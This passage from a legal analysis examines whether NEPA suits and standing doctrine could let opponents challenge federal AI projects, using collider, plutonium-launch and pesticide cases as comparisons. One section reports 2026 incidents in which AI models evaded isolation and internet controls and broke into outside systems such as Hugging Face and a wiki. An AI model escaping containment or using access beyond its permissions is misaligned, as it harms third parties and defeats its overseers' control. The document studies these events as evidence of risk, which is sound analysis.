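| Wagner, San Francisco (1999) | No injunction | No published opinion | No known ruling |
| *Hirt v. Richardson* (1999) | Injunction refused | Foreign policy, despite a probable NEPA violation | Not the ground |
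| Wagner, New York (2000) | Dismissed | He had already filed a similar suit | Not the ground |
| *Sancho*, district court (2008) | Dismissed | No "major Federal action" | Not mentioned |
| *Sancho*, Ninth Circuit (2010) | Dismissal upheld | No standing | Not mentioned |
| *Savannah River Site Watch* (2024) | Plaintiffs won, then settled | NEPA violation | Not the ground |

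## Environmental review as a ground for suit

Most of the collider and plutonium plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and opponents of a government AI project would have good reasons to do the same. NEPA binds every federal agency, including those that regulate nobody. It requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions that will significantly affect the environment, and this requirement gives courts law to apply even where Congress has left the choice of project to the agency. The plaintiff has to show only that the agency failed to study the danger properly, which is easier than proving that the project is dangerous.

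A plaintiff who wins a NEPA claim gets an environmental study. Colburn's *The Risk in Discretion* contrasts the Act's duty to prepare an environmental impact statement, which courts enforce, with its broad environmental goals, which they do not. An agency that has honestly described a serious risk may still go ahead. NEPA does not create a right to sue, so plaintiffs bring these claims under the APA and must identify a final agency action.

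Agencies write few full statements. When an agency is unsure whether a project's effects will be significant, it can write a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if it finds that they won't be. For kinds of project that rarely do much harm, such as leasing an office, it can apply a "categorical exclusion" and write neither document, unless unusual circumstances make harm more likely.

### Experiments that courts stopped or delayed

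On 5 October 1972 a federal judge in Hawaii halted the Air Force's Pacific Cratering Experiments because the Air Force had no final environmental impact statement. It had planned a series of large conventional explosions on Enewetak Atoll in the Marshall Islands to study the craters that nuclear weapons leave. The islanders, whom the United States had moved off the atoll in 1947 to test nuclear weapons there, wanted to go home and had sued. The order, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *The People of Enewetak v. Laird* (1972), also stopped the drilling, road building and clearing of vegetation, and required the islanders to post a bond of only five dollars. The Air Force later abandoned the explosions.

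A year earlier, the Supreme Court had voted four to three against delaying a nuclear test of about five megatons under Amchitka Island in Alaska. The Atomic Energy Commission had written an impact statement, and the objectors challenged its quality. Courts find it much easier to stop a project when the agency has not written the required statement.

The commission was also developing the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. It planned to study individual plants as it built them, and argued that a study of the whole programme would be premature. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. AEC* (1973), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit ordered the wider study. He reasoned that years of research spending can settle which technology a country will use before anyone builds a commercial plant. He said the timing of a study should depend on how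 soon the technology might succeed, how much anyone could already say about its effects, how severe those effects might be, and whether the programme was closing off alternatives. He would not let agencies dismiss all forecasting as a "crystal ball inquiry". The government had to publish a study of the whole technology, but the programme continued until Congress cut off money for its main demonstration plant in 1983.

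Wright's reasoning would fit a challenge to the Genesis Mission, since a large research programme can likewise commit the government to a technology before anyone knows its effects. But in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court weakened the precedent. It held that an agency owes an environmental impact statement only once it makes an actual proposal, and it rejected a similar balancing test that the D.C. Circuit had used for coal mining. *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* later made whole programmes harder to challenge under the APA. A plaintiff would now need a specific plan to challenge, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration's plan to make plutonium pits at two sites.

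*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) is closer to the open-model project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved a University of California experiment to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to reduce frost damage. The D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the experiment because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread beyond the field. It lifted a broader injunction that had stopped NIH from approving other releases. The scientists carried out the test in 1987, after more review.

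NIH had only approved someone else's experiment, much as the Energy Department might approve Arcee's release of Genesis-Science-1. Bacteria that multiply outdoors are also about as hard to recall as open weights. But the bacteria would have entered the soil and air directly, so their spread was an obvious environmental question, while a file of numerical parameters has no such direct effect on the environment.

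### What Congress and the agencies changed

In 2023 Congress defined a major federal action as one that the agency carrying it out "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". The definition excludes projects with little or no federal funding, and projects that have little or no federal involvement and whose outcome the agency cannot control. It also excludes actions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, which could rule out a suit over how the military uses a model abroad.

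This resembles the test that defeated the plaintiffs in *Sancho*, so a suit over Genesis-Science-1 would again depend on who pays for the model and who decides on its release. An agency's refusal to stop a private training run would probably not qualify. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Andrus* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the Interior Secretary did not need an impact statement when he declined to stop Alaska from killing wolves on federal land.

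The 2023 amendments also limit the study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. An agency does not have to do new research unless the results are essential to choosing between alternatives and it can get them at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. An agency might use this provision to avoid testing a model for dangerous abilities, although such tests are often quick and cheap compared with training.

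In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations. One of them would have been especially useful to people who fear AI, because it required agencies with incomplete information to consider catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. A plaintiff can still argue that a catastrophe is reasonably foreseeable, but can no longer cite that regulation.

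On 30 June 2025, the Department of Energy moved most of its NEPA procedures into guidance and kept some baseline requirements and appendices as regulations, according to the National Law Review. The department's announcement that it was "rescinding all NEPA regulations" overstated the change, and its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) still cites the regulations it kept. Plaintiffs may find it harder to enforce the procedures that are now only guidance. Under that guidance, *DOE NEPA Procedures* (2025), staff should ordinarily not consider the effects of "separate projects", especially those the department does not regulate.

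### *Seven County*

That instruction follows the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside because the Board had not studied enough of the effects of more oil drilling in the basin and more refining at the oil's destination. All eight participating justices voted to reverse.

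In *Seven County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called NEPA "purely procedural" and told courts to give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not study projects that are separate in time or place from its own, and even a flawed environmental impact statement does not automatically justify stopping a project. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) questions whether the Court was clarifying the old standards or announcing new ones, but lower courts quickly began relying on the decision to rule against plaintiffs. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, calculate that agencies won 71 percent of the year's appeals court cases and 92 percent of the 13 that followed *Seven County*. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and agencies usually won before 2025 too.

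Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result for a narrower reason. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway over what other people would do with the oil, so studying those effects would not have helped it decide. The Energy Department, by contrast, can refuse to publish a model because of what people might do with it, so on her reasoning misuse could be a proper subject for an impact statement. Kavanaugh's opinion gives that argument less support, because the department does not regulate the people who download a model and could describe their activities as separate from its own.

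Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* points out that the Court wondered, in a footnote to the majority opinion, whether Congress had ever meant courts to review NEPA documents. The Court did not decide the question, but the footnote could eventually matter more than the rest of the opinion. If the Court answered no, plaintiffs would lose the law to apply that has made NEPA so useful.

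### Data centers on federal land

NEPA is well suited to data centers because the building takes up land, cooling may use a lot of water, and the power supply may produce pollution. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (March 2026) described plans for a 10-gigawatt data center and 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at the department's Portsmouth site in Ohio, a former uranium enrichment plant. In July the department announced another campus at its Paducah site in Kentucky.

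No federal court appears to have ruled on a NEPA challenge to an AI data center on federal land by early December 2026. The closest dispute concerns the Townsite data center and is before the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved the project on about 80 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, making it the first data center the Bureau had approved on its land. The Bureau decided that its 2023 assessment of a solar farm for the same site was sufficient because the new project was "essentially like" the solar farm.

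The city and environmental groups appealed. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026) pointed out that a data center consumes electricity, whereas a solar farm produces it. The group also calculated that construction would take more than 560 acre-feet of water, compared with 25 for the solar farm. On 1 September the board suspended the approval. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) quotes the finding that the Bureau had probably acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" by treating the two projects as substantially the same. The board considered the national priority on AI infrastructure but still applied its usual standard, according to Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026).

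The Bureau then asked the board to set the approval aside so that it could reconsider, according to Groetzinger's *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026). Groetzinger counts at least 16 other proposals for data centers on the Bureau's land. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reports that the Townsite project was still in dispute on 2 December.

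Most other data center suits rest on different laws. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) surveys cases under state environmental review statutes, pollution laws, zoning rules and nuisance law. In one, the NAACP sued xAI over the gas turbines that power a data center. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss that suit because xAI supports military operations. The government could make the same argument about a data center that trains models for the Pentagon.

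Agencies may also try to avoid writing a study by using categorical exclusions, which a July 2025 executive order told them to create for data centers. In a suit over an aluminum smelter, Hill, Sanders and colleagues' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the Energy Department applied an exclusion and awarded money before anyone had chosen a site. If the plaintiffs win, the ruling could help people who object to federal funding for a data center that has no site yet.

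A suit about a building's power and water use would not force the agency to discuss what the AI model inside might do. These reviews can be narrow. The Department of Energy's *CX-271064* (2026) covers the lease of one floor of an existing building in Michigan as office space for about 75 people, most of them Los Alamos employees, whose research includes AI.

The environmental effect of training one model can also be fairly small. Suppose Genesis-Science-1 needed ten times as much computing as Trinity Large, Arcee's largest earlier model. On Nvidia H100 chips at typical efficiency, the training would use roughly 13 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 1,200 American homes use in a year. The planned Portsmouth data center could use that much in less than an hour and a half. Anyone arguing that NEPA covers the model itself will therefore have to rely on the harm it might cause after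 training.

### Harm from what the model does

The main obstacle is *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered letting the plant's undamaged reactor restart. Local residents argued that the commission first had to study the psychological harm they would suffer from living near a running reactor. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA covers human health, including mental health, but only when the harm has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and that risk is not itself a change in the physical environment.

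Rehnquist added that NEPA is not mainly about whether "the gains from any technological advance are worth its attendant risks". Many opponents of frontier AI want a court to make the government consider a question close to that one. But he did not exclude accidents themselves. The commission had already studied how a nuclear accident would affect the environment, and NASA did the same for an accident involving Cassini's plutonium. In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit faulted a federal agency for not looking hard enough at public safety before it allowed railways to carry liquefied natural gas, as Danko and colleagues recount. An unlikely disaster can therefore fall within NEPA if it would happen through a physical event.

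The table applies this test to some of the harms people fear from AI. It assumes that a federal agency controls the decision.

| Feared harm | Link to the physical environment | Does NEPA probably cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A data center's pollution and water use | Direct | Yes |
| A model running laboratory equipment releases a toxic chemical | Direct, if the accident is foreseeable | Probably |
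| Someone uses the model to make and spread a pathogen | Physical, but through a criminal's choices | Uncertain |
| An AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | Physical, but by a disputed route | Probably not without strong evidence |
| Fraud, job losses or political manipulation | Little or none | No |
| Anxiety about the model | None | No |

A laboratory accident may give the plaintiff the strongest claim. The Energy Department wants Genesis-Science-1 to run scientific work. If a laboratory let the model control equipment that handles hazardous material, a mistake could contaminate the air or water without involving any outsider. The department would control both the model's permissions and the equipment, so it could not easily argue that the danger came from a separate project.

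The pathogen case depends on how courts treat crimes by other people. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a nuclear waste facility. Later that year, the same court told the Energy Department to consider terrorism in its study of the biological laboratory at Livermore. The Third Circuit disagreed in a 2009 case about a New Jersey reactor, because it thought a terrorist attack was too far removed from the commission's decision to renew the reactor's licence.

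Publishing a model is harder to fit even into the Ninth Circuit's approach. At Livermore, terrorists might have released dangerous organisms that the government was keeping. With an open model, a criminal would have to download the weights, get useful advice, obtain materials and make the pathogen somewhere else. The plaintiff would answer that people worry about the release precisely because of this help, and that the department can prevent it by withholding the weights. Her argument would be much stronger if the department's own scientists had found that the model gave real help with making a pathogen, because the misuse would then be easier to foresee. Since *Seven County*, though, many judges would probably let the department leave the subject out of its environmental review.

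The department might also argue that publishing weights falls within its long-standing categorical exclusion for analysing data and distributing information. In 2020 the Department of Energy used a single determination to cover nine projects developing AI and other tools for advanced nuclear reactors. A plaintiff could reply that an exclusion does not apply in extraordinary circumstances, which the department's rules have traditionally defined to include "unique or unknown risks". But those risks must be environmental, so she would still have to overcome *Metropolitan Edison*.

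### What secret projects still owe

Secrecy does not exempt an agency from NEPA. In the late 1970s the Navy built ammunition bunkers at West Loch, on Oahu, Hawaii, that could hold nuclear weapons. It would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep any there. The Ninth Circuit ordered it to write a "hypothetical" impact statement on storing them.

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court reversed. Rehnquist explained that impact statements serve two purposes, making officials consider the environment and informing the public. NEPA lets an agency withhold anything exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, including properly classified information. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to study the environmental effects for its own use, even if the public could not read the study. But a court could not determine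 whether the Navy had proposed this without exposing the secret, so it could not review whether the Navy had complied.

The National Nuclear Security Administration would be in much the same position with the classified training run. If training the model could significantly affect the environment, the agency would have to prepare an internal study, but the plaintiff could not find out whether it had. Her leaked document would probably not help, because courts do not usually treat a leak as official confirmation. The agency could refuse to confirm that the project existed, and the judge would probably have to dismiss the claim.

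A plaintiff would have a better chance if the agency acknowledged the project and kept only the technical details secret. The agency could then publish the parts of its environmental review that were safe to release and put the rest in a classified appendix. A court could review the public part, as one did with the plutonium pit plan. For an AI model, however, the public part would probably cover the supercomputer's use of electricity and cooling water, while anything about the model's abilities would stay in the appendix.

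## Standing, and where the comparison with colliders and plutonium fails

A plaintiff who finds a law that binds the agency still needs standing to enforce it. The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that she must face a concrete injury of her own that is "actual or imminent", that the agency's conduct must cause it, and that a court order must be likely to prevent or repair it. People who fear a catastrophe have trouble with all three requirements, because the harm may never happen, and if it does, it will often come about through someone other than the agency. Such plaintiffs do not always lose on standing. The Large Hadron Collider suit ended that way on appeal, but the Cassini suit and the one about plutonium pits did not.

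### How likely must the harm be?

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to such foreigners for work and believed the government would listen in. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Here, the injury would occur only if the government targeted the plaintiffs' contacts, used this law rather than another, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting something, and caught a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but Alito wrote that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

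In a footnote, he acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Court listed the two phrases as alternatives, and it has never defined either with a number. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* quotes a leading casebook's suspicion that the decisions rest only on "the Court's own rough judgment" of how realistic a threat is.

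The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is more favorable to plaintiffs who fear a small chance of harm. The EPA had allowed exemptions from an international ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, which exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. The Council, an environmental group, relied on an expert who expected the 16.8 million pounds of new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

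The EPA put each person's lifetime risk of a nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000. An expert for the pesticide industry put it at 1 in 200,000. The Council had nearly half a million members, so the EPA's figure implies about 3.9 extra cancers among them and the industry's about 2.5. The judges inferred that two to four members would get cancer and held that this was enough for standing. The court had dismissed the case in March of the same year because it calculated the risk per year and found it trivial. It reversed that decision after the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate.

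Later cases have made this precedent less secure. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group claimed that a weak rule on tyre-pressure warnings would increase its members' risk of a crash. The D.C. Circuit required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. It asked for more evidence, and dismissed the claim the next year. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Sierra Club argued that some of its 700,000 or more members would surely visit forests affected by new Forest Service rules. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a group has to identify a member who will be harmed.

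*Summers* does not necessarily overrule the methyl bromide decision, because everyone lives under the ozone layer and the Council could have named any of its members. But the question is hard enough that Mank (2011), in the paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, wrote that his view had changed somewhat since his article a year earlier.

### Expected deaths and probable victims

Johnson argues that even a tiny chance of disaster matters if the disaster is large enough. By his arithmetic, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people is as bad as killing 100 for certain, and the same chance of human extinction is as bad as killing more than 700,000.

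Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million Americans. The expected death toll is 100, about ten times what the Council's expert predicted from methyl bromide. But there are roughly 340 million Americans, so each person's risk of dying is about 1 in 3.4 million. The expected number of deaths in a group with half a million members is about 0.15.

The risk is also distributed differently. In the pesticide case, one member's skin cancer does not depend on another's, so with 2.5 expected cases the chance that at least one member falls ill is more than 90 percent. In the AI example, a single event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a great many people and otherwise kills nobody. A judge looking for a probable victim would find one only in the pesticide case, even though the AI project has more expected deaths.

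A plaintiff can show a higher individual risk if the feared disaster would kill everyone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, about 13 times the cancer risk that the EPA calculated. Even the Brookhaven panel's revised upper bound of 1 in 100,000 is slightly higher than the EPA's figure. Wagner still would not have had an easy case, because the actual risk could have been lower than the panel's upper bound.

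The Cassini flyby is the reverse case. By the highest outside casualty estimate, it carried about 32 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people, or a risk of roughly 1 in 190 million per person. People who lived near the launch site faced a different, more local danger and had a better claim to an injury of their own.

In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand (2015) proposes an expected-value standard for injuries based on fear. Courts would multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which would help opponents of a dangerous AI project if they could supply a probability. Winters (2013), however, argues in *False Certainty* that quantifying risk can hide policy choices and leave room for self-interested manoeuvring. That worry applies strongly to AI because the people best placed to estimate the risk usually work for the agency or the developer.

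### What kind of evidence is there about AI?

In the collider cases, scientists could work out what current physics allowed, then check whether similar collisions in nature had destroyed the Moon or the stars. NASA's engineers estimated how often rockets and their parts fail, and could compare those estimates with past launches. Neither method transfers well to frontier AI, because nothing comparable happens in nature and the safety record of earlier models is limited evidence about a more capable one.

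Real incidents have occurred, however. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold.

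A similar but smaller incident followed in September, when an agent in a training run evaded OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company now uses during research. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's environment, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted.

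Wagner had no comparable evidence. No one had ever observed a dangerous strangelet, whereas an AI model that was supposed to be isolated has compromised a real company's systems. A plaintiff can use these incidents to answer the charge that her fear is science fiction. But they fall far short of proving that a federal project endangers her life, because the models belonged to private companies, the known damage was limited, and the developers eventually noticed.

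This suggests the plaintiff should claim a smaller injury than human extinction. A company with servers on the internet could argue that a government model with strong hacking skills, trained with weak containment, creates a substantial risk of a break-in. A judge would find that easier to accept than a risk of extinction, even though many of the suit's supporters would be worried about extinction.

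Test results are a second kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is useful evidence of what the model can do, but the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are based on capabilities, which do not directly establish the chance that someone will be hurt.

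The tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations missed and that appeared only when its staff later used the model internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

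Expert estimates of AI's largest risks vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists gave a median of 3 percent. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

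These figures are all far higher than the risk in the methyl bromide case, but they cover AI everywhere over many years. A plaintiff has to show how much risk one federal project adds. To match the EPA's 1 in 129,000, the project would have to account for about one five-hundredth of the 0.38 percent. That could be plausible for a secret government model at the frontier, but it seems unlikely for Genesis-Science-1, which is some way from it.

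The plaintiff also depends on what developers choose to reveal. Nolan (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. An agency running a classified project would probably disclose even less.

### Does an injury count if everyone shares it?

A concrete injury can support standing even if many people share it, as the Supreme Court explained in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), it had warned that otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". A government lawyer might still argue that a danger to all humanity is a matter for Congress, because it affects no plaintiff differently from anyone else. Courts do reject what they call generalised grievances, but those are abstract, such as a citizen's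 wish that officials would obey the law, whereas death is a concrete injury.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court also allowed a suit over a widely shared harm. Climate change affects the whole world, but Massachusetts could sue because rising seas were taking its own coastline. Justice John Paul Stevens added that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". Stevens thought a state deserved special consideration, however, and the sea had already begun to rise. An individual who fears a future AI disaster has neither advantage. Still, her main difficulty is showing that the danger is substantial and imminent enough, and the number of other people in danger should not count against her.

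Standing is a little easier to show when an agency has skipped a procedure that protects the plaintiff. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, Scalia gave the example of someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam. She can sue over a missing environmental study even if the dam is years away and the study might not change the decision. A person who lives beside Los Alamos could make a similar argument about a supercomputer there. Open weights have no single site to live beside, so an opponent of their release would have to show in some other way that it endangers her.

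### Criminals, models and the chain of causes

Many of the feared harms from AI would come through someone else's crime, and the government would argue that the crime broke the causal chain between its decision and the injury. The 2019 census case shows that this argument can fail. Several states feared that a citizenship question would make households with noncitizens less likely to respond, which would cost those states federal money. Ignoring the census is illegal, and the government argued that it was not responsible for people's choice to break the law. Chief Justice John Roberts found standing anyway, because evidence from earlier surveys made the reaction predictable.

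An opponent of open weights would need comparable evidence about misuse, such as a finding by the Energy Department's own scientists. General statements that criminals use AI would not be enough.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how the argument can fail. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decision to relax its conditions on the drug mifepristone. They argued that more patients would suffer complications, which the doctors would then have to treat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, found the links too speculative and warned that the same theory would let firefighters sue over looser building codes. A hospital that sued because it might have to treat the victims of an AI-assisted attack would face the same objection.

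Causation may be easier for the plaintiff to show if the model itself causes the harm. Suppose a model that a national laboratory is training gets out of its test environment and damages a company's network. There is no criminal to blame, and American law does not treat software as a person whose choices relieve its operator of responsibility. The government would own the computers, have ordered the training, and control the safeguards. So a plaintiff challenging the classified training run would probably find causation the easiest part of standing to show, and would struggle most to get evidence of the risk.

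A plaintiff who blames a broad policy instead of a specific decision will struggle to show causation. Twenty-two young people sued over three executive orders from 2025 that promoted fossil fuels. The trial court found that the orders contributed to their injuries but dismissed the case, according to Public Justice's *Lighthiser v. Trump*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 2 June 2026, in *Lighthiser v. Trump*, without deciding whether the plaintiffs had been injured. The judges thought the young people could only speculate that agencies would act because of the orders. They cited *Clapper*, where the government might have used some other power to listen to the same calls.

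The court also found that an injunction was unlikely to help, because agencies could take similar steps under other laws. Enforcing one would have required a judge to check whether each of hundreds of decisions secretly relied on the orders. Adler's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes another youth climate suit that the court rejected in 2026, on all three parts of standing. The *Lighthiser* plaintiffs' lawyers complained in Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that young people now have to fight the policy one agency action at a time.

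*Lighthiser* is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but the same reasoning would count against a suit challenging the whole Genesis Mission order. A suit to stop one official from approving the release of one model would fit within the usual limits much more easily. The judge would know exactly which decision caused the feared harm and would not have to supervise the rest of the department.

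### What if somebody else would build it anyway?

Redress is a more serious problem for AI than it was for most of the earlier projects. Nobody else would have flown plutonium past the Earth if a court had stopped Cassini, but private companies will carry on training their own models if a court stops a government one. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult. If the head of a leading company cannot be sure of slowing the field, a judge with power over a single agency is unlikely to slow it.

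In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, Roberts made a similar argument in dissent. American cars produced a small share of the world's greenhouse gases, and China and India were increasing their emissions, so he doubted that regulation would save any coastline. Stevens answered for the majority that a smaller increase in global emissions is still worth having, whatever other countries do. A plaintiff in an AI case would rely on Stevens. Her argument would be weaker if equally capable open models were already available, because someone who wanted to misuse Genesis-Science-1 could download one of those instead.

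She could argue that even a temporary delay would protect her. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people fix security flaws before attackers widely gain the same abilities. If that is right, keeping a model with strong hacking skills off the internet for six months would leave more time for repairs. This argument is stronger for a model that leads the field than for one that is catching up.

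When an agency refuses to intervene, the danger comes from the private company's conduct, which the agency may have no power to stop. *United States v. Texas* (2023) is a further obstacle to standing. The Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests, largely because courts do not usually recognise one party's interest in having the government enforce the law against another. A researcher who wanted Commerce to act against a developer could therefore lose on standing before the court considered whether *Heckler v. Chaney* barred review.

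The strength of each part of standing varies across the earlier projects and the four test decisions.

| Project | Injury | Cause | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | Weak without evidence that the danger is real | Direct if the agency runs it | Possible at Brookhaven, but not at CERN |
| Plutonium launch | Better for people near the launch site | Direct | Good before launch |
| Open-model project | Depends on what the model adds to existing ones | Through misusers, and perhaps Arcee | Only before release |
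| Military purchase | Better for a service member who must rely on the model | Direct for harm from military use | Can stop the use, but not the model's existence |
| Classified training run | Hard to prove, because the evidence is secret | Direct if the model escapes | Good, if anyone learns of it in time |
| Refusal to intervene | Depends on the private project | Mainly the company's conduct | Weak, because the agency may lack the power |

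### Where AI is a different kind of project

Apart from the question of standing, the earlier lawsuits took place in a different setting because space launches carrying nuclear material had an established safety process. From 1977 a presidential directive required White House approval for launches with significant amounts of nuclear material, after a review by experts from several agencies, and NEPA required a public study. In 2019 President Trump replaced the directive with a memorandum that sorts launches into three tiers and sets numerical guidelines. For example, the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 times an average American's yearly dose, should not exceed 1 in 100,000.

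No comparable process governs a federal AI project, so a plaintiff has fewer documents to read, fewer deadlines to watch and no official limit to hold the agency to. But the absence of such a process could help her on the merits. Judge David Ezra let the Cassini launch proceed largely because NASA had studied possible accidents in detail, and an agency that had never estimated its model's risks would have no similar study to cite.

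A launch also happens once, whereas developers train models repeatedly. If each training run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a hundred runs would carry a chance of about 1 percent. Johnson gives the same warning about federal research generally, that the odds may eventually "catch up with us". Colliders fall between the two because they run for years. Johnson noted in 2016 that Brookhaven had upgraded its machine and extended the programme without a new safety assessment.

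A plaintiff challenging AI training has some advantages over the Florida groups that fought NASA. If she misses one run, she can challenge the next. Training is also easier to interrupt than a countdown. OpenAI stopped and restarted its work twice in about two months, although it acknowledged that meeting the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays". A judge might therefore see less harm in a short pause than Ezra saw in delaying a fuelled rocket on the pad. But ordinary training has no launch day, and its danger may build up over thousands of small technical choices, none of which resembles a decision that a court could review.

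Released weights also differ from plutonium in that a developer spreads them on purpose, while NASA's plutonium would have spread only if something went wrong. This helps a plaintiff who sues before release, because she does not have to prove that the model will get out, and she can show that release cannot be reversed. She does have to prove that spreading the model is harmful, which no one needed to prove about plutonium.

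### Posner's argument about value

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner questioned whether the Brookhaven collider was worth any risk at all. He saw no military or commercial use for its experiments, which mainly satisfied scientific curiosity. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and assumed, for illustration, a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year, and on his rough guesses about the benefits, the collider was not worth the money.

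The government would have a much stronger answer about AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, creating new businesses, helping to find treatments for disease and strengthening national security. A judge might discount some of this because OpenAI sells the product, but the Pentagon would make the security argument too, and courts usually listen to it. Posner's $60 million a year would be small compared with the benefits of a mission that is supposed to double the productivity of American science and engineering.

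His method does not always favour the government. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be $60 billion. The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody agrees on. The value of AI will probably hurt plaintiffs most when they ask for an injunction, because a judge then has to weigh the harm of stopping the project. That value should not affect whether they have an injury or whether the agency followed the law.

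### Where the comparison holds

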